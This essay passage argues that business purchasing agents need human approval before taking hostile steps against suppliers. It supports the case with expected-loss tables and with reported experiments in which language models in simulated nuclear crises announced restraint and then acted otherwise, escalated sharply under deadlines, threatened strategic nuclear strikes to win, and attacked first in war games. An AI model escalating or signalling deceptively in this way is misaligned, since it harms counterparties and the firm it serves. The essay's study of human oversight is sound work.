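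But the supplier would then have to fear punishment for a clerk's mistake in somebody else's warehouse. It might protect itself by demanding cash in advance or keeping another customer ready to take the slot, and those precautions could look hostile in turn. Knowing about the gate gives the supplier some reassurance, because it can expect that a person will consider any serious step and that there will be time to telephone before the damage spreads. Governments give similar assurances about nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use them, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

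The supplier has to believe that the gate exists. The manufacturer could describe it in the contract and put the approving manager's name and telephone number on every hostile notice. A notice without a name would then be a sign that something had gone wrong and a reason for the supplier to call before responding.

The reassurance is greatest when both firms have gates, but even one gate makes a quarrel much less likely to grow. Suppose the supplier's agent takes a first hostile step by mistake, and each hostile step costs the manufacturer $10,000. An agent without a gate responds to 90% of hostile steps with one of its own. An agent with a gate does so only 30% of the time, because the manager usually telephones instead.

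| Who needs approval to reply | Expected number of hostile steps | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | 10.0 | $100,000 |
| Only the supplier's agent | 2.6 | $26,000 |
| Only the manufacturer's agent | 1.8 | $18,000 |
| Both agents | 1.4 | $14,000 |

The manufacturer can therefore benefit from a gate before its suppliers adopt their own. The danger is that a supplier without a gate can deliberately exploit the delay, acting against the firm all weekend while its manager is away. If a partner has a record of unscrupulous dealing, the firm needs faster approval or stronger measures that its agent can take without approval. The problem is milder when both firms have gates. If both managers are away, orders may stall until Monday, but neither firm will have escalated against the other.

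### Language models in simulated crises

The figures above assume that an opponent notices restraint and takes advantage of it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) found language models doing this in simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time, and the software occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one without telling the opponent that it was an accident.

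Nine games had no stated deadline and twelve did. Leaving out games in which a model played itself, the results were as follows.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it, and its opponents learned that they could safely press harder. With a deadline, it became far more aggressive. The median of its most extreme action per game rose from 175 (nuclear posturing on Payne's scale) to 900 (above a threat of strategic nuclear attack). In one game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

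Threats seldom made an opponent back down in these games. The other side de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. An agent that expects a firm letter to settle a dispute with another agent may be wrong.

The game's rules explain part of this. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory, so restraint was a losing strategy almost by design. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the effect of time pressure can't be separated from the rest of the scenario. Two of GPT-5.2's games ended in all-out nuclear war. The main text attributes both wars to the simulated accidents, although several footnotes describe them as the model's choice.

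*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) isolates the effect of a known endpoint in a simpler experiment. In each period, two copies of a model chose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking a peaceful opponent and worst by staying peaceful under attack. Four models played 20 games each in every condition.

| Condition | Games that ended in war |
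|---|---|
| Two players, unknown end | 65% |
| Two players who knew there were ten periods | 100% |
| Three players, unknown end | 81.3% |
| Two players who could exchange messages, unknown end | 42.5% |

If players know that a game ends after period ten, they have no future peace to protect in that period. A player therefore attacks in period ten, so its opponent attacks in period nine, and so on back to the start. A supplier in the last week of a contract is in a similar position, so the manager might want faster approval then. War was less common when the players could send each other messages, even though the messages were not binding. This supports letting an agent talk freely to the other side while its proposed hostile actions wait for approval.

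Such results can be unstable, especially from a tournament of 21 games. Jensen and colleagues put 9,514 prompts about nuclear policy to eight models, five times each. On the prompts about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, though the researchers shuffled the order of the options on each run, which may account for some of the disagreement. When they added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons rose for three of the models. They didn't test deadlines.

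None of these experiments placed an approver between a model and its action, so how opponents treat a gated agent is still untested. The experiments do suggest that an agent that seems restrained in unhurried tests may propose harsher steps when time is short. A supplier can create time pressure by writing "accept by five o'clock". When the purchasing agent requests approval, it should therefore tell the manager who set the deadline and what the firm would lose by missing it.

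### Shortening the wait

The manager can approve a step in advance for a situation she can define. During the 1989 encounter with two Libyan fighters, an officer on the aircraft carrier John F. Kennedy radioed the American pilots that hostile intent was probable and that they could respond on their own authority. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's account, they received this permission before they needed it. After Srebrenica fell in July 1995, the UN moved its part of the decision on air strikes from civilian officials to its generals. When a mortar attack killed dozens of people in Sarajevo that August, NATO began a sustained bombing campaign within two days.

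Before leaving on Friday, the purchasing manager could give the agent written permission to spend up to $15,000 on parts from another firm if the supplier hasn't confirmed a delivery by noon on Saturday. The software can check each term, and the permission expires on Monday. She should be much slower to approve a penalty in advance, because the condition may be met for a reason she didn't foresee, such as a clerk going home without booking in the goods.

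Deputies make a timely answer more likely. If the manager responds in time only 20% of the time, a supplier in the model will encroach. Adding one deputy who is equally available but keeps different hours raises the chance that either responds in time to 36%, which is enough to deter the supplier. If both take the same public holidays, the figure may stay close to 20% on the days when it matters most.

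A deputy with the manager's authority also needs to know her reasons. Grechko and Garbuz, the deputies who ordered the shot at the U-2 over Cuba, had a clear but mistaken idea of what their superiors wanted. The software should pass a request to the deputy only if the manager hasn't answered. If the agent could also ask the deputy after the manager had refused, it would have a second chance to get approval.

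Stronger holding measures reduce the need for fast approval. In the model, if the mild measure costs the supplier $8,000 instead of $4,000, approval has to arrive in time in only 10% of cases. If it takes away the whole $10,000 gain, the supplier has no reason to encroach even when the manager never answers. Some measures can remove the gain without punishing anyone. If the contract says that the manufacturer pays only for goods its warehouse has counted, the supplier gains nothing from short deliveries. Glenn Snyder, a scholar of military strategy, called this deterrence by denial.

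A holding measure can become the hostile step it was meant to postpone. If the agent can pause a supplier's account for an hour and renew the pause whenever nobody answers, the supplier could be locked out all weekend without anyone's approval. An opponent might set off alerts to get a rival supplier's account paused. The agent should therefore be able to impose a pause only once, and only a person should be able to extend it. If neither the manager nor a deputy answers, the account reopens after an hour, and a real thief may get the rest of the drawings. A firm that can't accept that risk needs someone on duty at night.
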